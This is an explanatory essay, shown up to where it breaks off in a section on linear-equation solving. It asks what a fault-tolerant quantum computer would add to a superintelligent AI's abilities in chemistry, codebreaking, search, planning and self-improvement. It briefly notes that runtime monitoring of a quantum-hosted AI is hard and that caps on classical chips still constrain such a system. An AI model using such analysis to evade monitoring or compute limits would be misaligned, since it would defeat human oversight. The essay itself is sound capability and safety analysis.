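# Would quantum computers expand what a superintelligent AI could do, and what would that change for AI safety?

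## What a quantum computer is, and how the question arose

A quantum computer stores and processes information in the states of quantum systems, such as single atoms, ions or superconducting circuits. Ordinary computers, including the chips that now run AI models, are called classical computers. For a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers and working out how the electrons in a molecule behave, a quantum computer needs far fewer steps than the best known classical method. For most other problems, it helps modestly or not at all.

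A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. None exists yet, but AI safety researchers, who study how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, try to work out in advance what one could do. A superintelligence might have a large quantum computer. What it would gain from that computer depends first on what quantum computers are good at, which popular accounts tend to get wrong.

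### Amplitudes and interference

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has two complex numbers called amplitudes, one for the outcome 0 and one for the outcome 1. The squared size of an amplitude is the probability of seeing that outcome when someone measures the qubit, so the two squared sizes add up to one. Measuring the qubit gives a single ordinary bit and wipes out the original amplitudes, and measuring it again gives the same bit.

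A pair of qubits has four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. At 300 qubits the amplitudes outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. An engineer can put two qubits into a superposition (a state with several non-zero amplitudes) in which all four amplitudes equal ½. Each outcome then has probability ¼, so measuring gives one of the four at random, as two coin tosses would. Many popular accounts conclude from the number of amplitudes that a quantum computer tries every possible answer at once. Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, identified this in *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) as the mistake that leads to the others.

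Amplitudes are useful because, unlike probabilities, they can be negative. Contributions to an outcome reinforce each other if they have the same sign and cancel if they have opposite signs, in which case the outcome never appears. Physicists call this interference. The designer of a quantum algorithm has to arrange the interference so that the wrong answers cancel and the right one remains, without knowing beforehand which is which.

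A small puzzle due to Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani shows how that can work. A sealed program takes two bits and returns one. It follows one of four rules, which have the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11:

- 00: always return 0
- 01: return the second bit
- 10: return the first bit
- 11: return 1 if the two bits differ, and otherwise 0

Which rule is inside? A classical computer has to run the program twice, because each run gives one bit and there are four possibilities to tell apart. A quantum computer needs one run:

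1. Set all four amplitudes to ½.
2. Run the program on the superposition, in such a way that the amplitude changes sign for every input on which the program returns 1.
3. Mix the amplitudes. If the amplitudes of 00, 01, 10 and 11 are a, b, c and d, the new ones are ½(a+b+c+d), ½(a−b+c−d), ½(a+b−c−d) and ½(a−b−c+d).
4. Measure.

If the program returns the second bit, the amplitudes develop like this:

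| Outcome | At the start | After the run | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 01 | ½ | −½ | 1 |
| 10 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 11 | ½ | −½ | 0 |

The measurement gives 01, the rule's label, with certainty. For each of the other three rules, it likewise gives that rule's label. With n bits, the classical computer needs n runs and the quantum computer still needs only one.

Now suppose that the program follows none of the four rules and returns 1 only on the input 11. After the run the amplitudes are ½, ½, ½ and −½. The mixing step leaves them unchanged, so the measurement gives a random result. The program acted on all four inputs "at once" in both cases, but only in the first did its outputs follow a pattern across the inputs that interference could pick up. Theorists call such a pattern structure. Shor's algorithm for factoring also exploits structure, in the form of a hidden period.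 Finding a single marked input takes a different routine, Grover's algorithm, which gives a smaller speedup.

Real qubits are fragile because anything that picks up information about them, such as a stray electric field or a warm object, acts as an unwanted measurement and spoils the interference. Error correction addresses this by combining dozens or even thousands of error-prone physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. A quantum computer is fault-tolerant if it corrects errors faster than they accumulate, which lets it run long computations. Nearly everything that follows assumes a fault-tolerant machine.

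### What a quantum computer can compute

Theorists compare computers by how the number of steps they need grows with the input size n. Polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, counts as efficient, while exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon becomes impractical. BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third. The one-third limit is a convention, since repeating the run and taking the majority answer can make the error as small as desired. The matching class for classical computers that can make random choices is BPP.

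BQP contains BPP, since a quantum computer can run any classical program and can generate random bits by measuring qubits. BQP also lies inside EXP, the class of problems that a classical computer can solve in exponential time, because a classical computer can write down the whole list of amplitudes and update it one step at a time, as the table above does for two qubits. For 50 qubits the list has about 10¹⁵ entries, near the limit of what the largest supercomputers can hold in memory, and every further qubit doubles it. So a classical computer can compute anything a quantum computer can, and the two differ only in how much time and memory they need.

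For some problems the difference seems enormous. Theorists speak of an exponential speedup when the running time of the best known classical algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the problem and that of the quantum algorithm grows only polynomially. They compare against the best known classical algorithm because nobody has proved that BQP is larger than BPP. Most experts conjecture that BQP does not contain the NP-complete problems, which are the hardest of the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly and include many scheduling and routing problems.

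Some writers have hoped for more than speed from quantum computers. In *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, Grabowska and Gunia (2024) describe a line of thought, from Nick Bostrom in 1998 through Ben Goertzel and others, that ties the arrival of superintelligence to growing computing power and counts on quantum machines to help. They think this hope depends on hypercomputation, which means computing what no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory) can compute. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. Grabowska and Gunia argue that quantum machines cannot perform hypercomputation.

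Grabowska and Gunia reject quantum hypercomputation, the idea that a quantum computer could compute things no Turing machine can. They point out that a Turing machine can simulate any quantum computer, which is enough to refute the idea. They also answer the argument that one qubit could in theory store unlimited information because an amplitude can take infinitely many values. They reply that the Bekenstein bound limits the information a finite region of space can contain, which excludes infinite precision. They add that very little of what a qubit holds can be read out, since Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that measuring n qubits yields at most n bits.

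Grabowska and Gunia are right about hypercomputation, but their step from there to superintelligence is weaker. An AI could outthink people without solving the halting problem, and a machine that did in an hour what would take a classical computer a trillion years would change what an AI could do, even if it computed nothing uncomputable. Grabowska and Gunia accept that quantum computers may bring exponential speedups in special cases, mostly problems about quantum systems, but argue that solving such problems would not on its own produce a superintelligence. They may well be right, but an AI that is already superintelligent would need a quantum computer only as a tool, and speedups in those special cases could matter a great deal to what it can do.

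### How the question arose

The subject first came up in AI safety as a question about what researchers should learn. Jaime Sevilla was then a summer fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Pablo Moreno was a doctoral student of quantum computing in Madrid. They disagreed about whether work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would still be useful if advanced AI relied on quantum hardware. In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) tentatively concluded that alignment researchers did not need a deep understanding of quantum computing.

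They argue that researchers tend to state a problem precisely, then solve it in theory, and only then find practical solutions. Computer chess followed this path from Claude Shannon's paper of 1950 to the defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997. Quantum algorithms have helped at the last stage. Shor's algorithm factors numbers faster, but factoring was already precisely defined. Alignment, in their view, was still at the first stage, with no agreed statement of the problem. They therefore treat a quantum computer as a "black box accelerator". It may create a compute overhang, meaning extra computing power that existing algorithms can suddenly use, but they expect no comparable jump in insight.

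If that is right, someone designing a safe agent can ignore whether it will run on a quantum computer, just as they can ignore whether it will run on graphics chips or serial processors. They can reason about a classical equivalent of the quantum agent, even if that equivalent would be exponentially slower. The real agent would still have the extra speed, but Sevilla and Moreno argue that a design that is safe only as long as the agent cannot get exponentially more computing power is not really safe.

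They made an exception for methods that monitor a system while it runs, because reading a quantum state midway disturbs it. They also worried that extra computing power might make crude search methods practical and so lead to AI that is harder to understand. They called the article "exploratory" and warned that they could have overlooked key considerations.

"More computing power, not new insight" is a plausible description of quantum computing up to 2019, but it doesn't settle what an AI could do with that power. If a superintelligence lacked only the computing power to reach some dangerous result, an accelerator would be enough. Sevilla and Moreno recognized this, and their open questions include whether quantum machine learning would make AI much more capable and whether quantum simulation of materials would lead to better classical chips.

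The question in its present form dates from March 2022, when Moreno, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as PabloAMC, posted *Meditations on careers in AI Safety*. The post asked for advice on choosing between a postdoc in AI safety and a job at a quantum computing startup. In the comments, Moreno was "95% sure" that advanced AI would not use quantum computing. Mantas Mazeika, a machine-learning researcher, suggested staying in the quantum field because the safety community needed people to think about what capabilities quantum computing would give AI. Moreno replied that many quantum algorithms offer only a quadratic speedup, which cuts a task of N steps to about √N, and that error correction would slow the computation by some ten orders of magnitude, leaving little advantage on generic problems.

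Mazeika had meant something else. What could a superintelligence do once it *had* a quantum computer, whether or not quantum computing had helped to create it? Mazeika asked about three things in particular:

- **Forecasting.** A superintelligence that can see only half the chessboard can still lose. Would a quantum computer help when the trouble is missing information?
- **AlphaFold.** Google DeepMind's AI system predicts the shapes of proteins on classical chips. Had such systems made quantum simulation of chemistry pointless, or would a quantum AlphaFold beat the original?
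- **Simulation.** Do the exponential speedups apply only to quantum systems, or to complex systems more generally?

Moreno answered, "I think it would be an AGI [artificial general intelligence] very capable of chemistry," with a smiley. Moreno used "chemistry" to mean electronic structure, the arrangement and energies of the electrons in a molecule or material, which determine its chemistry. Moreno added that AlphaFold works because proteins behave mostly classically, and doubted that a quantum AlphaFold would do better. Moreno did not address the question about forecasting. Moreno knew quantum algorithms well, but this was a quick reply in a thread about someone's career and gave little argument.

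### Three possible answers

The most skeptical answer is that quantum computers would change little. On this view, the overhead of error correction cancels out the quadratic speedups, and classical AI takes over much of the chemistry through surrogate models, which are machine-learning models trained to predict the result of a simulation or experiment without running it. Codebreaking stops being useful once everyone has moved to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signatures that run on classical computers but resist quantum attack. Moreno held something like this view about everything except chemistry.

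A middle answer is that quantum computers would change chemistry and codebreaking and leave other areas roughly as they are. Those two are the areas with known exponential speedups and obvious uses for the results.

In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) expect an AI system that can use a quantum computer to do better than one that can't at optimisation, scientific simulation, sensing and perhaps even chess. Both have a stake in the question, since Maria Spiropulu is a physicist at Caltech and Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory. They count at least seventy known algorithms with a quantum advantage in scaling and expect many more, but the count is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes algorithms with only modest speedups. They also concede that a quantum computer can exchange only comparatively few bits with the outside world, and that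 nobody knows yet whether the theoretical advantages matter for machine learning in practice.

Still, people drew up that list of seventy, and a superintelligence might make it much longer. AI systems have already begun to improve quantum programs. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes a system in which teams of AI agents write quantum programs and use the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the programs are correct and how much computing they require. The system uses proofs instead of tests because no computer today can run the programs at full size. The agents improved on earlier results by a factor of 290 in quantum arithmetic, by factors of 11, 8 and 2.5 in simulations relevant to fusion, photochemistry and drug metabolism, and by at most a factor of 1.4 in parallel search. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*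 (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) likewise describes the work as helping to model fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes, which are the kinds of uses the middle answer covers.

In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed circuits and a separate program checked and scored them. In seven of eight tasks, the new circuits needed significantly fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive three-qubit operation) than the best earlier ones. In the eighth, the search produced a new design for modular inversion, an operation in number theory. Savings like these bring useful quantum computers closer by reducing the resources needed for known kinds of quantum computation. But for quantum computers to change much about what a superintelligent AI could do, they would have to provide exponential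 speedups on problems where nobody has found one.

A theorem from November 2026 rules out one place where a superintelligence might have looked for those. The startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Claude model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, explains the setting with a row of closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1. Only the number of times an algorithm looks into the boxes is counted. If the contents are random and the question has a yes-or-no answer, then for most inputs a classical algorithm can estimate how likely the quantum algorithm is to answer yes, using at most polynomially more looks.

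Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, sketches why. If a quantum algorithm looks in the boxes T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits inside them. According to the theorem, a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 is either nearly constant or has a variable whose influence (roughly, how much flipping that one bit tends to change the value) is at least about 1/d⁶. The classical algorithm opens the box with the influential bit, substitutes that bit into the polynomial, and repeats until the polynomial is nearly constant. The polynomial's value then shows what the quantum computer would most likely have answered.

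Even a superintelligent AI could not get around this theorem, but the theorem is narrow. It limits the number of times an algorithm looks at the input, not total computing time. Aaronson stresses that it does not apply to Shor's algorithm, whose input is periodic and far from random, or to the simulation of physics and chemistry. It also does not cover all problems with random inputs. In 2022, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an exponential speedup for a search problem, where the task is to produce a solution instead of a yes or a no. Nobody knows how many useful problems have structure that people have not noticed.

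### What to compare with

The capability a quantum computer adds to a superintelligence is whatever the same superintelligence couldn't do with only classical computers, its own simulations and surrogate models, and access to a laboratory. Suppose a superintelligence with a quantum computer finds a new battery material in a month, where human chemists would have needed twenty years. Most of that difference may come from the AI being a far better chemist. If the same AI would have needed six weeks without the quantum computer, the quantum computer saved about two weeks.

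The classical baseline is high, and it rises as people find better algorithms. Aaronson observed in Quanta Magazine that conjectured quantum speedups have repeatedly gone away because someone found a classical algorithm that did about as well. A superintelligence would presumably find more, which weakens much of the usual evidence for quantum speedups. Spiropulu and Neven, for instance, argue that AI without quantum computers will not be able to factor large numbers efficiently, based on about fifty years of failure to find a fast classical method. That failure is weaker evidence about an AI that is much better at mathematics than about human mathematicians, and no one has proved that factoring is hard for classical computers. So the value of a quantum algorithm to a superintelligence depends on both how far it beats today's best classical method and how likely the superintelligence would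 be to match it without a quantum computer.

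## Search, planning and optimisation

A computer can solve many problems by trying candidates one after another and checking each. The candidates might be passwords, timetables, sequences of moves or versions of a program. Grover's algorithm speeds up every search of this kind, including an AI's brute-force search for plans or for ways to improve itself. However, the speedup is only quadratic, and the slowness of quantum hardware cancels most of it.

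### Grover's algorithm

Take again the sealed program that returns 1 only on the input 11. The mixing step from Bernstein and Vazirani's puzzle gives a random result for it. In 1996 Lov Grover found a mixing step that works. For a program with N possible inputs, one of them marked, the algorithm runs like this:

1. Give every input the same amplitude, 1/√N.
2. Run the program on the superposition so that the amplitude of the marked input changes sign.
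3. Replace each amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 0.785√N times in total, then measure.

With four inputs, the amplitudes after step 2 are ½, ½, ½ and −½, and their average is ¼. Step 3 turns each ½ into 0 and the −½ into 1, so one run of the program finds the marked input with certainty. A classical computer might need three. With eight inputs, the amplitudes develop like this:

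| Iterations | Marked input | Each other input | Chance of finding the marked input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78.1% |
| 2 | 0.972 | −0.088 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.575 | −0.309 | 33.0% |

The third iteration makes things worse because each iteration is a rotation, and the third goes past the peak. If θ is the small angle whose sine is 1/√N, the marked input has amplitude sin((2k+1)θ) after k iterations. The amplitude peaks when the angle (2k+1)θ reaches 90 degrees, which takes about (π/4)√N iterations, or roughly 0.785√N. For a million inputs, 785 iterations are enough, while a classical computer needs half a million runs on average.

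The speedup comes from the rule that probabilities are squared amplitudes. Early on, each iteration adds about 2/√N to the marked input's amplitude, so the chance of success after k iterations is about 4k²/N, compared with k/N for k random guesses.

Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1997) that no quantum algorithm can beat Grover's by more than a constant factor. They first consider a program that marks nothing. Each time a quantum algorithm runs this program, it spreads its amplitudes over the N inputs, and the squared sizes add up to at most one. Over T runs they add up to at most T, so at least one input receives a total of no more than T/N. Changing the program to mark that input affects only the small amplitudes on it, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this shifts the final quantum state by at most 2T/√N. If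 T is much smaller than √N, the state is almost the same as when nothing was marked, and no measurement can reliably tell the two cases apart. In 1999 Christof Zalka showed that even the constant in Grover's algorithm, 0.785, is the best possible.

No superintelligence could get around this limit if it treats the program as a black box, running it without examining how it works. But it could also examine the program. A sudoku solver, for example, can use the rules of the puzzle to avoid trying every possible grid, and can beat Grover's algorithm on a classical computer.

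### What error correction costs

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, calculated how long a quantum computer would need to run before a quadratic speedup made it faster than a classical computer. They assumed superconducting qubits and the surface code, an error-correction scheme that arranges physical qubits on a grid and checks them for errors about once every microsecond. Under these assumptions, a single Toffoli gate, the quantum counterpart of a basic logic step, takes about 170 microseconds. A classical processor's clock cycle takes a third of a nanosecond, and the processor often does more in that cycle than one Toffoli gate can.

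Suppose one check takes time t_Q on the quantum computer and t_C on the classical one, and the quantum computer needs M checks where the classical one needs M². They break even when M = t_Q/t_C, at which point both take t_Q²/t_C. If S classical processors share the work, the break-even time is S times longer.

For a concrete case they took simulated annealing, which improves a candidate solution through many small random changes, on a standard test problem with 512 variables. One step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on a classical core. The break-even times depend enormously on the size of the speedup:

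| Speedup | Against 1 core | Against 1,000 cores | Against a million cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row is realistic for annealing. Babbush and colleagues include the other rows for comparison. The columns matter as much as the rows because most problems with a quadratic quantum speedup are also easy to split among many classical processors.

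Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, made assumptions more favourable to quantum computers and reached the same conclusion. They imagined a quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits that can all be acted on at once and can each interact with any other, and compared it with a single classical chip of a size manufacturers can already make. The chip would do about 550 trillion low-precision multiplications a second and the quantum computer about 10,500. For a quadratic speedup to let the quantum computer overtake the chip within a million seconds (just under twelve days), each check could use at most 68 elementary logic operations, which is about enough to test whether two 32-bit numbers are equal.

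Loading data is also slow. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their quantum computer could read in one gigabit a second, one ten-thousandth of the chip's rate. Database search, which popular accounts often give as a use for Grover's algorithm, is one of the things it does worst, because a classical computer could search the whole database faster than the quantum computer could read it in.

*Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) gives a somewhat more optimistic estimate for a problem in finance because it uses better circuits, but it still finds that a quadratic speedup is unlikely to give a practical advantage on a modest fault-tolerant machine. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), which came out of a US government workshop, considers it unlikely that quantum hardware will ever carry out elementary operations faster than classical hardware. Any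 quantum advantage therefore has to come from using fewer operations.

### Are ten orders of magnitude lost?

Moreno told Mazeika that error correction would reduce speed by some ten orders of magnitude. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how speed is measured. A Toffoli gate takes about 500,000 times as long as a clock cycle, which is less than six orders of magnitude. A whole annealing step takes about 60 million times as long as its classical version, which is nearly eight.

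Moreno's figure of ten orders of magnitude is right for throughput, meaning how much work a whole device does per second. Hoefler and colleagues' throughput figures for multiplication on classical and quantum devices differ by a factor of about 50 billion. Babbush and colleagues also arrive at ten orders of magnitude, but they multiply the time an operation takes by the amount of hardware it occupies. Moreno's figure is therefore roughly right for brute-force search, where a classical computer can make many checks at once, but it overstates the quantum computer's disadvantage in a calculation where every step has to wait for the one before.

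An exponential speedup would soon make up for even a ten-billion-fold slowdown, though, because the slowdown is constant. Ten billion is about 2³³, so if the classical running time doubles with each extra atom in a simulation and the quantum running time hardly grows, 33 more atoms would cancel the slowdown. A quadratic speedup would make up for it only in a vast search.

### How long a search would have to run

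Suppose that a check takes a tenth of a second on a quantum computer, enough for about 600 Toffoli gates, and that a classical chip makes a billion checks a second. Grover's algorithm needs 0.0785√N seconds to search N candidates. The chip needs N divided by a billion. The two are equal when N is about 6 × 10¹⁵, and by then both have been running for 71 days. (The chip would on average find the answer halfway through, so the fair figure is nearer five months.)

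A superintelligence would have more than one chip, and a large data centre holds at least 100,000. Against that many, the quantum computer breaks even only after about 20,000 years. To break even within a day, it would have to complete each check in less than 40 microseconds, but a single Toffoli gate takes four times that long.

Adding quantum computers speeds up a Grover search only by the square root of their number. A hundred classical chips search a hundred times as fast as one, but a hundred quantum computers search only ten times as fast. If they divide N candidates equally, each needs 0.785√(N/100) iterations, a tenth of what one machine would need to search all N. Zalka proved that there is no better way to share the work. Short runs are inefficient because the chance of success grows at first with the square of the running time. A Grover search stopped a tenth of the way through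 has about a 2.4% chance of success, compared with 10% for a classical search stopped at the same point.

In this example, pairing every classical chip with a quantum computer would bring the break-even time back to 71 days, regardless of the number of pairs. A fault-tolerant quantum computer is likely to cost far more than a chip, so anyone who needs an answer quickly would do better to buy chips.

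Faster quantum hardware could greatly shorten these break-even times, because they depend on the square of the quantum computer's time per check. Making quantum checks ten times faster cuts the break-even time by a factor of a hundred, while making classical chips ten times faster lengthens it only tenfold. In the annealing example, against 1,000 classical cores, Babbush and colleagues find that Toffoli gates 100 times faster would cut the break-even time from 880 years to 32 days, and gates 1,000 times faster would cut it to 7.7 hours. They think a thousandfold gain would probably take a significant breakthrough, and even with perfect control electronics, measuring the qubits would still take time. A superintelligence might well achieve such a breakthrough. Better programs would help too, but the AI agents that Kohli described improved parallel search by at most a factor of 1.4, which would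 halve the break-even time if the whole gain came from shorter checks.

*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) is more hopeful and lists optimisation among the tasks for which machines capable of 10⁹ to 10¹² quantum operations might be useful. The annealing example needs about 1.6 × 10¹¹ Toffoli gates to break even against one classical core, which is within that range. Breaking even against 1,000 cores takes a thousand times as many gates, far more than those machines could run.

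### Yes-or-no questions about random data

The discussion so far concerns one kind of search. For yes-or-no questions about unstructured data more generally, the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem shows that a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer queries, or looks at the input, than a classical computer.

In the exact statement, p is a polynomial of degree d in n variables, each of which is 0 or 1, and its values always lie between 0 and 1. Its variance, Var(p), measures the spread of those values over all 2ⁿ inputs. The influence of a variable is the squared change in p when that variable flips, averaged over all inputs. According to the theorem, some variable has influence at least a constant times Var(p)^(5/2)/d⁶, a bound that does not depend on n. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) give a simpler version of the proof with weaker exponents.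 They note that the best earlier bound for general polynomials shrank exponentially as d grew.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses a small example with four variables:

p = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes p by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The bits x₁ and x₂ each have an influence of 0.02, and x₃ has an influence of 0.01. The variance of p is 0.0725, but it falls to 0.01 once a classical algorithm has read x₄. The algorithm can then guess p to within about 0.1 without reading any other bit.

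More precisely, the consequence for quantum algorithms is that a classical algorithm can imitate any quantum algorithm that makes t queries, to within any error ε and on all but any small fraction δ of inputs, using a number of queries polynomial in t, 1/ε and 1/δ.

So an exponential saving in queries requires a question that is defined for only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Aaronson and Ambainis looked for a general theorem of this sort in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2009). The periodic inputs of Shor's algorithm easily meet this requirement. For example, only one in 2⁹⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits repeats every 100 bits.

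In August 2026, Blanc and colleagues proved the consequence for quantum algorithms that read their input in a fixed number of parallel rounds. PSI's system later completed a proof of the full conjecture on the third day of a run, and the Lean proof checker verified it.

The theorem limits only the number of queries, which hardly matters for many problems. For example, a classical computer can read a 2,048-bit number in 2,048 queries. The difficulty of factoring it lies entirely in the calculation that follows.

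The theorem also allows polynomial savings, which can be large. Hoefler and colleagues mention that for black-box yes-or-no questions that make sense for every input, a quantum computer can gain at most a quartic (fourth-power) speedup. In the annealing example, a quartic speedup would cut 880,000 years to 4.9 hours. Few quartic speedups are known, and some of those are for artificial problems, but no theorem rules out a superintelligence finding one for a problem people care about.

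Nor does the theorem cover optimisation, which asks for a solution, as Yamakawa and Zhandry's search problem does.

### Optimisation with structure

Bollmann and Hess (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Techniques for Decoded Quantum Interferometry* that quantum algorithms for optimisation long came in two kinds. Some run an adjustable quantum circuit many times and tune it by trial and error. Others use Grover's algorithm to speed up part of a classical method. Neither kind offered a convincing exponential speedup.

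*Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Jordan, Shutty and colleagues, 2024) introduced a third approach. Its best example is fitting a polynomial to data, using arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as hours do on a clock. Each of many points has a list of allowed values, and the task is to find a polynomial of limited degree that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible.

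The algorithm prepares a superposition in which better solutions have larger amplitudes, so that a measurement is likely to give a good one. Because it cannot build this superposition directly, it first builds the Fourier transform of it, which is a superposition of patterns of errors in a coded message. To finish this step, it has to erase its record of which error pattern goes with which message, and it can do that only if it can work out the errors from the corrupted message. Decoders for error-correcting codes solve this problem. A final Fourier transform then gives the superposition of good solutions. The more errors the decoder can correct, the better those solutions are.

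For polynomial fitting, the code is a Reed–Solomon code, the kind that protects data in QR codes, and fast decoders for it have existed for decades. Suppose that half of all values are allowed at each point, and that the polynomial has a tenth as many coefficients as there are points. The simple classical method forces the polynomial through allowed values at a tenth of the points and leaves the rest to chance, so it succeeds at about 55% of all the points. Decoded quantum interferometry reaches about 72%. Jordan and colleagues know of no classical polynomial-time algorithm that does as well.

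Classical algorithms compete better with the quantum algorithm on less structured problems. Jordan and colleagues also tested it on a sparse problem, in which each equation involves only a few variables, and then designed a classical solver that beat it. In 2025 Ojas Parekh found that for MaxCut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, the quantum algorithm gives a useful guarantee only on networks that a classical computer can already solve exactly and quickly. Eric Anschuetz, David Gamarnik and Jonathan Lu found that, on typical random instances of the sparse problem, the quantum algorithm faces the same obstacle that is thought to stop the best classical ones.

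That leaves polynomial fitting over finite fields, where the speedup depends on the algebra of Reed–Solomon codes. A superintelligence might find a classical algorithm that uses the same algebra, which would eliminate the quantum advantage. It might also find similar algebra in more important problems. But problems such as scheduling a factory or planning a campaign are very different from polynomial fitting, and nobody has shown that they have similar algebra to exploit.

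### A classical surprise

In October 2026 AI systems overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a belief about how hard search is for classical computers. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether any choice of values for n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ checks. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. Many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on it.

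OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent and a polynomial factor. It counts the solutions as well as deciding whether there are any. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

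This classical algorithm takes fewer steps than Grover's only when n is extremely large. Grover's algorithm takes about 2^(n/2) steps to search all 2ⁿ choices. Leaving out the constants, the new algorithm's exponent is still about 0.97n for a million variables and 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the details of the algorithm that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Anthropic's version beats brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, according to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Computer scientists call such an algorithm galactic, because it beats its rivals only on inputs too large ever to occur in practice.

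So the refutation gives an AI no new power to search. It matters more as evidence about which algorithms are still undiscovered. Most experts had believed the hypothesis for 27 years, so similar beliefs about what classical or quantum algorithms cannot do now deserve less weight.

Classical algorithms for 3-SAT have long been faster than plain Grover search. For a problem with n variables, the best ones with proven running times take about 1.31ⁿ steps, while Grover's algorithm takes about 1.41ⁿ. A quantum computer can reduce the 1.31ⁿ to about 1.14ⁿ, but this is also a quadratic speedup, with the same overheads.

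### Planning and self-improvement by brute force

An AI looking for the best plan of twenty steps, with ten options at each step, would have 10²⁰ plans to search. If each check takes a tenth of a second on a quantum computer, as before, Grover's algorithm would need about 25 years to find the best plan, while the 100,000 classical chips would need twelve days.

Checking a plan also means predicting what would happen if someone carried it out. For Grover's algorithm to work, that prediction has to run as a program inside the quantum computer, on a superposition of all the plans, so it cannot include a real laboratory experiment or another person's real reaction. The search could therefore only find the plan that does best in the AI's simulation, and a faster search would not make the simulation more accurate. It might even do harm, since a more thorough search is more likely to find a plan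 that does well only because of a mistake in the simulation.

Self-improvement by brute-force search looks even less promising. Suppose an AI tests a trillion variants of a small neural network, and each test takes a billion multiplications, which is very little by current standards. On Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical quantum computer, a single test would take about 26 hours and the whole search more than 2,000 years. Their single classical chip would finish the search in three weeks. Training each variant before testing it would multiply both search times. This estimate doesn't cover other ways quantum computers might help with machine learning.

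A fault-tolerant quantum computer of the kind people now expect to build would therefore add very little to a superintelligence's ability to search for plans or for better versions of itself. The number of classical chips it controls would matter far more, so having a quantum computer as well would not make limits on those chips pointless as a safety measure. Reasons to reconsider would be quantum hardware that runs logical gates thousands of times faster than current estimates, or a cubic or better quantum speedup for a problem that resembles planning or program design. Such a speedup could come with little warning, because it requires only a new algorithm, and AI systems are now finding proofs and algorithms that people had failed to find for decades.

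## Training and running AI models on quantum hardware

AI developers train a neural network by gradually adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. Training and running a model both consist mostly of linear algebra, which a quantum algorithm from 2009 seems to speed up exponentially. Nobody has yet found a way to apply that speedup to AI models, but if someone did, a quantum computer could make the AI itself smarter or cheaper, instead of only giving it a useful tool.

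### Solving linear equations

Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd devised the quantum algorithm for linear equations usually called HHL. Given a matrix A and a list of numbers b, it looks for the list x that satisfies Ax = b. Many statistical methods, such as fitting a line to data, require solving such equations. With N unknowns, a classical computer needs at least N steps just to write down the answer. HHL stores the answer in the amplitudes of about log₂N qubits (20 qubits for a million unknowns), and under the right conditions its running time also grows only with the logarithm of N.

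Two equations are enough to show how it works:

1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1
0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ = 0

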